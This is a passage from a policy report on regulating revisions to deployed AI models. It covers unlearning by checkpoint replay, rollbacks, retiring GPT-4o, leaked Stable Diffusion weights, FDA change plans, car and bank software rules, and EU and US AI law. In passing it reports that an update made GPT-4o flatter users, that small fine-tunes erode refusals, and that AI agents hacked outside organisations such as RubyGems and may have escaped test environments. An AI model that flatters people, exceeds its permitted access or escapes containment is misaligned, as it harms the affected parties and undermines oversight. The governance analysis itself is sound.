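Removing one document by rolling back to a checkpoint that predates it means repeating half the training run on average. Removing a monthly batch of 40 means repeating about 97.6% of the run, which would cost the hypothetical provider almost $98 million, compared with $100 million for full retraining. After a year of 480 such requests, only checkpoints from about the first 0.2% of training would be free of all the deleted documents. The method is therefore much better suited to a recent fine-tuning run than to the original training.

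Exact replay also works only if the provider has kept the log from the start and uses the same hardware, software versions, number format and division of work between processors as the original training run. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Before allowing any deletion, the system trains for 100 steps twice and checks that the results match byte for byte.

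Replaying reinforcement learning requires more records, because the model generates its own training answers. *Unlearning at Scale* lists this as future work, so its basic log wouldn't be enough to replay an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter people.

The experiments are much smaller than commercial training. The first used a tiny model on an ordinary processor, and the replayed weights didn't match because the starting checkpoint had already learned from some of the examples to be forgotten. The weights matched bit for bit in a controlled run that met the conditions, but that run replayed only two updates. A later version of the paper reports exact matches for three language models with up to 2.8 billion weights, each trained on a single graphics processor. It tests only single deletion requests, not a series of them, and doesn't claim that the method satisfies the GDPR.

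### Filters, prompts and other parts of the service

A rollback that changes only the weights may leave the service running a combination of weights and instructions that nobody has tested. For example, OpenAI wrote its emergency system prompt for the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a provider leaves such a prompt in place after restoring a less flattering version, the prompt might make the model too blunt.

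The provider can't simply restore every component to its January state either. A January document store may still contain a page that someone has since had deleted, and a January classifier won't recognise a jailbreak that researchers reported in March. Components that shape the model's ordinary behaviour should go back together, while deletions and emergency protections stay in force:

| Component | What to do when returning to an earlier version |
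|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Restore the chosen versions, after repeating any deletions made since then |
| System prompt | Restore the version that matched the weights, then add back instructions that still protect people |
| Safety classifiers | Keep newer protections, unless they caused the fault |
| Document store | Restore its settings if necessary, but don't restore deleted documents |
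| Deletion filters | Keep the newest list |
| Saved user memory | Check entries that the faulty version created |

OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. After a rollback, the older model might still read notes that the faulty version saved about a user. Testers should check the restored combination before release, including its old deletions, because weights from March and classifiers from April may never have run together.

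### Customers who depend on the old version

Some people valued the style that OpenAI had partly corrected. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes people who had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing manner. OpenAI (2026) adds that some users needed more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model.

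OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. If ChatGPT still had 500 million users then, that would have been half a million people. The model remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Withdrawing a model from an app therefore doesn't remove it from every service, and other companies that host it may drop it on different dates.

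Businesses can depend on a version in less visible ways. A company may have written prompts, checked answer formats and trained staff around one model, so even a safer replacement can break its software. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice before the planned retirement of chatgpt-4o-latest. Organisations can also turn on some older models in ChatGPT for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

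Such notice is reasonable for an ordinary retirement but too slow for a dangerous fault. Anthropic's customers got no comparable notice when it suspended Fable 5. A provider can prepare by keeping a tested fallback model and telling customers which model that is. If the provider must withdraw the old version because it contains deleted data, a filter can protect the person the data is about during a short transition.

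### Copies of downloaded weights

A provider that has published a model's weights can't roll back other people's copies. The AI company Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI and released it for download. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes concerns that people were using the model to produce child sexual abuse images, and that such images may have been in the training data of models like it.

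In August 2024, Runway's page for Stable Diffusion v1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. According to an archived copy on the site, Runway removed the page. The weights stayed easy to find. When the user aki0327 reported a download error on the site's forum, someone replied suggesting another page with the same content. Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for that copy.

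The removal mainly broke software that fetched the model from the old address. A host could look for exact copies by comparing file hashes, but changing a single weight defeats this check. People can also keep copies on their own computers or share them elsewhere, and a corrected version helps only if users install it.

Removing official copies can still make a harmful model less convenient to obtain and stop new services from adopting it by default. But the developer can't fulfil a deletion request in copies that other people control. Developers who plan to publish weights therefore have to deal with personal data, copied works and dangerous abilities before release, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

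## Precedents from medical devices, cars and banks

A regulator that examined every patch from scratch would struggle to keep up with one provider that released 13 a year, let alone with a whole industry. Medical devices, cars and banks also depend on software that changes often, and their regulators have found ways not to approve each change separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes. Vehicle authorities audit a carmaker's system for managing updates, and American bank supervisors advise banks to have independent experts check their models.

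### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a medical device, and must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model on new scans can be such a change. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and Congress gave this a legal basis in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. FDA staff stressed in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, that these plans are optional.

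The FDA finalised its advice on plans for changing AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their impact. The FDA's 2024 text explains each of these parts in detail. The August version also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

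In the description, the manufacturer lists specific changes and the performance it expects from each. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, all of them testable. It also wants to know how often updates will come and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age. The FDA will also consider devices that update themselves without human approval, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

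The protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance, keeps the test data away from the developers, and compares each new version with the original device and the last modified version. If a change fails because of something in the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider how to return devices to an earlier version.

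In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then explains how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. The manufacturer therefore has to consider cumulative harm before making the first change.

The plan has its own version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorising the device. The device's labelling should tell users that a plan exists. After an update, it should also explain what changed, which data the manufacturer used and how well the current version performs. It should leave out planned changes that users don't have yet, because a doctor might rely on them.

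The manufacturer must usually apply again to make a significant change that the plan doesn't list, to make a listed change by a different method, or to alter the plan itself. Selling a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

Another rule limits drift from one application to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA examined before any planned changes were made. However, once the FDA has cleared a later application that includes those changes, new devices can be compared with the changed version. The FDA asks about that version's current performance but doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan. In principle,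 a series of small permitted losses in performance could therefore become part of the new baseline, much like the decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

### Three changes to one diagnostic model

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices flags chest X-rays that seem to show a misplaced feeding tube, so that a radiologist can look at them first. Its authorised plan covers retraining the model to catch more misplaced tubes and making it work with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the percentages blank, but if the original model catches 85% of misplaced tubes, the plan might require the retrained model to catch at least 90%, with a 95% confidence interval that stays above 85%.

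The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 400 X-rays that show misplaced tubes. The model catches 368 of them, or 92%, with a confidence interval from about 89% to 95%. If it does as well on the new X-ray machines as on the old ones, the manufacturer can update the labelling and release the new version without applying to the FDA. With only 40 test images, 37 correct answers would give about the same rate, but the interval would start at about 84% by the same calculation, so the change would fail.

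Next, the manufacturer uses the same images to train the software to recognise a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer must submit a new application because the plan doesn't mention this function.

The manufacturer can also lose its permission by departing from the protocol. If the plan requires three radiologists to judge whether each tube is misplaced but only one is available, the manufacturer will probably have to apply again, even if the retrained model scores 92%. The FDA reaches the same conclusion about a hypothetical maker of ventilator software that had to use a different method to determine the correct answers.

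In these cases, whether a change is allowed doesn't depend on how much of the model it alters. Retraining may be allowed even if it alters every weight, while a new function needs approval even if it uses the same images and works equally well.

### How many devices have plans, and how one performed

Most manufacturers of AI devices don't use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, writes that 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way to notify users. Dabek and colleagues conclude that manufacturers face barriers that nobody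 has yet identified.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile because those 28 plans would make up almost two-thirds of the 43, while the 168 devices are only about a fifth of the 794. The researchers probably identified devices or plans differently. In both counts, more than four-fifths of the devices had no plan.

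Evidence on how devices perform after planned changes is scarcer still. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software falls back on the first version.

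The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom the software correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan required strong evidence that neither rate had dropped by as much as 10 percentage points, and the update passed. The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published rates imply that version 2 corrected eight mistakes and made two new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, so the update didn't improve detection of milder disease.

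The plan seems to have worked as intended for this update, but one update doesn't show whether it would work over a long series, and some of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes Fibresolve. The margin is also wide for software that detects 41% of cases, since a drop of 10 points would make it miss almost a quarter of the patients it used to find. If the company compares every later version with the first, that loss can't recur with each update. But if it keeps testing on the same 300 patients, it may gradually adapt its updates to them.

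### Software updates in cars

Carmakers can change the software in vehicles that people already own. In many countries, an authority approves a vehicle type once, and the manufacturer can then build any number of cars to that design. A later update could make those cars differ from what the authority approved. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which took effect that January, addresses this problem for vehicles that permit software updates. According to Zastrow's *UN Regulation 156* (2021), the regulation aims to ensure that the software complies with the type approval and continues to do so.

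To get type approval, a vehicle manufacturer must pass two separate assessments, according to *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis. Authorities audit the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures and records for handling updates throughout a vehicle's life, and they assess the vehicle type itself. The manufacturer must also be ready to prove, whenever an authority asks, what software each vehicle type uses and whether a new update affects the approval.

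A car manufacturer can release a fix for the radio without going back to the approval authority, because its records should show that the fix doesn't affect any approved system. If a change to the steering affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before releasing it.

A software identification number, called an RXSWIN, links the software in a car to its approval. *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, from the testing company UL, gives the example of steering software, whose number starts with RX79, after UN Regulation 79, and continues with the manufacturer's code for the specific version. The number should be unique for each version in each vehicle type. An inspector can read it from the car to check whether the software is approved, according to UL's *Software Update Management System*. By contrast, Abraham and Bucknall found no language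 model provider that let outsiders match an answer from its API to the version in its safety report.

The audit lets an authority supervise many updates without examining each one, but it doesn't show that any particular update is safe. The audit rules also change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a proposal that certificates state which series of amendments they cover, because a manufacturer may have to alter its management system to meet a newer series.

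### Independent checks in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, estimate losses and detect money laundering. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on such models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

The agencies recommend "effective challenge", in which experts critically examine each model from its development onwards. These experts need to understand the subject, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about which department does it.

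To validate a model, reviewers examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it still works as customers and markets change. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 new loans, or about 200, will default. If 350 default, the reviewers can see that the model or the economy has changed, and the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

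Under SR 26-2, how often and how thoroughly a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance has no separate procedure for approving changes. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may prevent this. In that case, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. The agencies also recommend assessing the combined risk of a bank's models, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions.

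In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, including chatbots, from this guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI model are still covered. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded models under its general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves.

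SR 26-2 is only advice, even for the models it covers. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from another of the three agencies, confirms that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### How well the precedents fit language models

These regimes work best when a product has a defined purpose, its maker can foresee the changes, and someone can measure the results. The feeding-tube software clearly takes on a new purpose when it starts checking for collapsed lungs. But people use a chatbot for letters, medical questions, programming and many other tasks that nobody listed before its release. Almost every update would need approval if a regulator treated each new ability as a new purpose, but almost none would if it defined the purpose as answering questions.

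A language model is also hard to divide into parts that a regulator could approve separately. A car's steering software has its own regulation and its own identification number, so a fix to the radio doesn't change that number. In a language model, the same weights produce addresses, recipes and refusals. A patch that removes Anna Berg's address could affect all three, so a regulator that had approved the model's refusals would have to check them again after every change to the weights.

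The provider can foresee many changes. It doesn't know in January that Anna Berg will ask in August for her data to be deleted, but it can expect about 40 deletion requests a month. It could specify the unlearning method, the size of each patch and the tests without knowing whose data it will remove. Nobody can describe next year's jailbreaks in this way, so the bank agencies' allowance for urgent needs is a better precedent for them than the FDA's list of planned changes. The provider could install an emergency filter before validating it fully, then monitor it closely.

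Measurement is the hardest problem. Surgical tissue samples supported the diagnosis for 284 of the 300 patients in the Fibresolve study, and a bank eventually learns which borrowers default. No comparable evidence can settle whether a model would refuse every dangerous request, or whether some wording of a question would still produce Anna Berg's address. A provider would also struggle to write the FDA's assessment of cumulative impact, because there are no published measurements of refusals over a long series of deletion patches.

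When an update fails, these regimes can largely rely on the old version. A manufacturer keeps the old version of a medical device in use if a planned update fails its tests, and a car must be able to return to its previous software if an update fails. But after a failed deletion patch, the old version of the chatbot still contains the address that the provider has to remove. The provider's plan would need a further step, such as a filter that protects Anna Berg while engineers prepare another patch.

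Other parts of these regimes would carry over with little change. A provider can set its pass marks before seeing the results, compare each version with both the original and the latest, and give every version an identifier that outsiders can read. A regulator can audit the provider's procedures, as vehicle authorities do. Reviewers who can stop a release would also help with faults that no test covers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway.

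For the hypothetical provider, a plan that combined these elements might set limits like the following:

| Revision | Allowed without a new review | Needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly deletion patch | Removing personal details for up to 60 people by a listed method, if the model passes every test against both the previous version and January's | A different unlearning method, or a measurable fall in refusals since January |
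| Emergency filter | Installing it the same day and reporting it to the regulator | Keeping it for more than 30 days without full validation |
| Safety classifier | Retraining it to catch more attacks or block fewer harmless requests | Permitting a subject that it used to block |
| General update to the main weights | None | Every release |

Such a plan would handle most of the provider's yearly demands and leave regulators more time for the changes that are hardest to predict. But it would be only as good as its tests, and researchers know least about the refusal test in the first row. Companies also might not volunteer for it, since few manufacturers of much simpler devices have.

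The FDA can enforce its plans because a device needs FDA authorisation. A similar plan for a chatbot would bind the provider only if a law gave some regulator comparable power. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for changes that a provider defined in its first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

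## When AI law treats a revised model as a new one

The exception for changes defined in a first assessment is part of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Under those rules, one unplanned change can make a system legally new. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and under these a model legally remains the same however often its own developer revises it.

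### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Before a company sells a high-risk system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The assessment covers a stated purpose. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

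*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys software to rank outside applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could shift its results between demographic groups. It might lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without altering any code or weights. The vendor might also replace the language model inside the software with a newer version.

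CERRE wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and don't count, as EU authorities already do for medical software. Its list of changes that might affect compliance includes unlearning, new system prompts and reconfigured filters. A deletion patch or an emergency filter could therefore require a new assessment if the model is part of a high-risk system.

A provider can avoid having a revised model treated as a new one by planning its changes ahead. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented are not substantial modifications. This rule resembles the FDA's change control plans, and it gives providers a reason to define their planned changes broadly.

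It is hard to know in advance what a change to a model will do. In a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues knew of no technique that could limit in advance how far fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would appear soon. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have since certified such limits, but only for small models and single layers. The provider of a large model can plan how to modify and test it, but can't guarantee how it will behave afterwards.

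These rules don't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which will give some vendors a reason to delay improvements.

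### A permitted update that harms another system

In another of CERRE's examples, every vendor follows the rules and patients may still be worse off. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
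- System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards, and alerts staff sooner if A rated them as high-risk.
- System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The vendor of System A retrains it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned this update in its first assessment, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other vendors tested their systems with A's old scores.

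Suppose the old version overestimated the risk for elderly patients and gave one 80-year-old a risk of 12%, while the new version correctly gives 8%. System C treats anyone above 10% as high-risk, a threshold its designers chose because, on the old scale, it picked out the patients who needed close attention. It alerts staff when a high-risk patient's pulse passes 100, but waits until 120 for everyone else. If this patient's pulse is 110, System C would have alerted staff under the old score but doesn't under the new one. System D may then conclude that the patient is doing well and suggest sending them home.

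Nobody changed System C, so its vendor has no modification to assess, and the vendor of System A may not know that C exists. The Act requires vendors to monitor high-risk systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems, but CERRE points out that it gives companies little guidance on notifying one another of changes. Only the hospital can see the whole chain. It could hold back the update until it had run old cases through all four systems, and ask A's vendor how many patients would change risk class.

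A single system can also drift a long way through its own permitted updates. CERRE suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has together amounted to a substantial modification. This is one of the few legal proposals that deal directly with cumulative damage. It would work only if the provider compared the current version with the one it originally assessed. CERRE also warns about the cost of such checks and wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series of papers.)

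### One model throughout its life

The idea of a substantial modification is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no conformity assessment and no single intended purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main training on a huge amount of data. Anything the original provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

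The hypothetical provider therefore still has one model after its 13 patches. It must keep the documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout. If the model poses systemic risk under the Act, which the law presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. The ten-year period for keeping documentation presumably starts in January 2026 and does not restart with each patch.

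The Commission's preliminary guidelines were stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a change by the original provider would have created a distinct model if the change used more than about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the final text applies a compute threshold only to changes made by anyone other than the original provider.

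Under the final rule, a provider needn't delay an urgent patch for fear of creating a new model. Oddly, though, the rule seems to create more legal work for a provider that uses the more reliable method of deletion. To remove Anna Berg's address, the provider could retrain from scratch without her page, but that would start a new pre-training run and so, it seems, a new model with its own documentation. Approximate unlearning is less reliable but would keep the old model.

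### When an outside modifier becomes the provider

Companies often fine-tune models that someone else developed. The Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it asks whether the company used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is

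$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 \times 10^{25} = 10^{25}.$$

A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of a fixed number instead, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ if it doesn't. When it's unclear who made the change, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the Commission considers who controls the weights.

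A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, assess the new model's risks, and reduce them.

Deletion patches come nowhere near this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 400 billion weights, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, needs

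$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.25 \times 10^{13}) = 3 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. Suppose an outside company makes a monthly deletion patch by training all the weights on a million tokens. The patch takes $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about one four-millionth of the threshold. Even if the company made 489 such patches and the Commission added them together, the total would be more than 8,000 times too small.

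Yet a change of this size can seriously weaken a model's refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 lost more than half its safety score after training on 15,000 harmless examples. Even at 500 tokens per example and three passes through the data, that would be 22.5 million tokens, compared with 2 trillion in Llama 2's original training. A company that fine-tuned a larger model in the same proportion would reach only about 1/30,000 of the threshold.

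The case for the European Commission's rule is mainly practical. A company that wants to fine-tune a model on its product manuals can estimate in minutes how much computation the fine-tuning will take, whereas thorough safety tests might cost more than the fine-tuning itself. The Commission wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

Making the threshold relative also treats small and large models alike. If a company trains a model's weights on $D_{\text{new}}$ tokens and the original developer used $D_{\text{old}}$, the number of weights $N$ cancels out:

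$$\frac{6ND_{\text{new}}}{6ND_{\text{old}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}.$$

The test is then whether the company used more than a third as much text as the original developer. Under a fixed threshold, a company that chose a larger model would need less text to cross it.

A rule based on behaviour would be harder to apply. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to measure how much a modified model differs from the original. Testers can compare the two models' abilities across many tasks or their answers to individual questions. Either way, someone has to decide how much difference makes a new model, and the researchers conclude that there is no objective answer. Two companies with different test questions could also reach opposite conclusions about the same change.

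These are good reasons for using computation to decide who must write the documentation, but not whether anyone tests the modified model for safety. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that a company had significantly changed a powerful model's systemic risk by removing its refusals with very little training. However, the Commission's summary for companies presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a company below it would have a reasonable defence.

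Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a change below the threshold, although fine-tuning can introduce new biases and risks. Orrick takes this silence to imply that the original provider stays responsible, even though it didn't make the change. If a bank downloads a model and fine-tunes it on loan decisions, the developer may never learn that the bank's version exists. Behavioural triggers like those Abraham and Bucknall propose could catch such a change, but only if somebody tested the bank's version.

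### When a revision requires a new safety report

Even though a patched model legally stays the same model, its provider may have to reassess it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why each model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The chapter gives five examples:

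- One of the conditions that the company had listed as invalidating its justification has occurred.
- The model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use have changed materially or are about to, for instance through further training.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
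- New evidence, such as a better test method, suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the company is updating its report because it changed the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed.

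Asking whether the report's justification still holds is a better safeguard against gradual damage than the one-third rule. If 13 patches each lowered the refusal rate by one percentage point, the provider should update the report even if no single patch seemed large enough to matter.

But it can do so only if it notices the decline. A refusal test as small as Kaplan's could miss a 13-point fall, so the provider could honestly believe that its model hadn't changed and skip the six-monthly update too.

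California's SB 53 similarly requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

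The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides which modifications require a new report. One developer might count any measurable fall in refusals, while another might count only new dangerous abilities. The second could repeatedly weaken its model's refusals without publishing a new report. The state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but the penalty does little good if the framework sets a lax standard.

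New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach. From January 2027, it too will require a report when a developer deploys a substantially modified frontier model, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest developers.

Both states cover only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. California counts later fine-tuning toward this total, but in practice monthly patches would not bring a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations over the threshold. The EU would presume that such a model poses systemic risk, while neither state would require a report on it.

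### The power to restrict or recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information and documents, and test a model itself or through experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* also lets it require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading information or refuses access to its model.

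According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and to use its formal powers when talks aren't enough. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in August, after several hacking incidents involving AI models.

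On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Researchers had published details that day of an attack by such agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier's reply that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Three days later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, he said that companies had to prove their services were safe in order to operate in the EU. He described the Commission's powers but did not announce an order against any model.

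By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But if the escaped model is an unreleased revision of one already on sale, the Commission could argue that its own guidelines count the two as the same model, with the same duties. That argument would be weaker for a model from a new pre-training run.

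By the same reasoning, a company should not be able to escape a recall by releasing a patched version under another name, though no recall could retrieve downloaded weights.

The Commission also has to know which version of a model it is dealing with. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. Companies that build on a model may notice a revision before the Commission does. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them report suspected breaches, which could include a provider's failure to update its documentation after a revision.

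The AI Office is unlikely to have enough staff to test every patch itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Act gives the Commission a way to make providers do more of this work. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider of a model with systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. A provider could commit, for example, to test refusals after every patch against a fixed earlier version and report any measurable fall. Such a commitment would resemble an enforceable change control plan, but the Commission would probably obtain it only after something had gone wrong.
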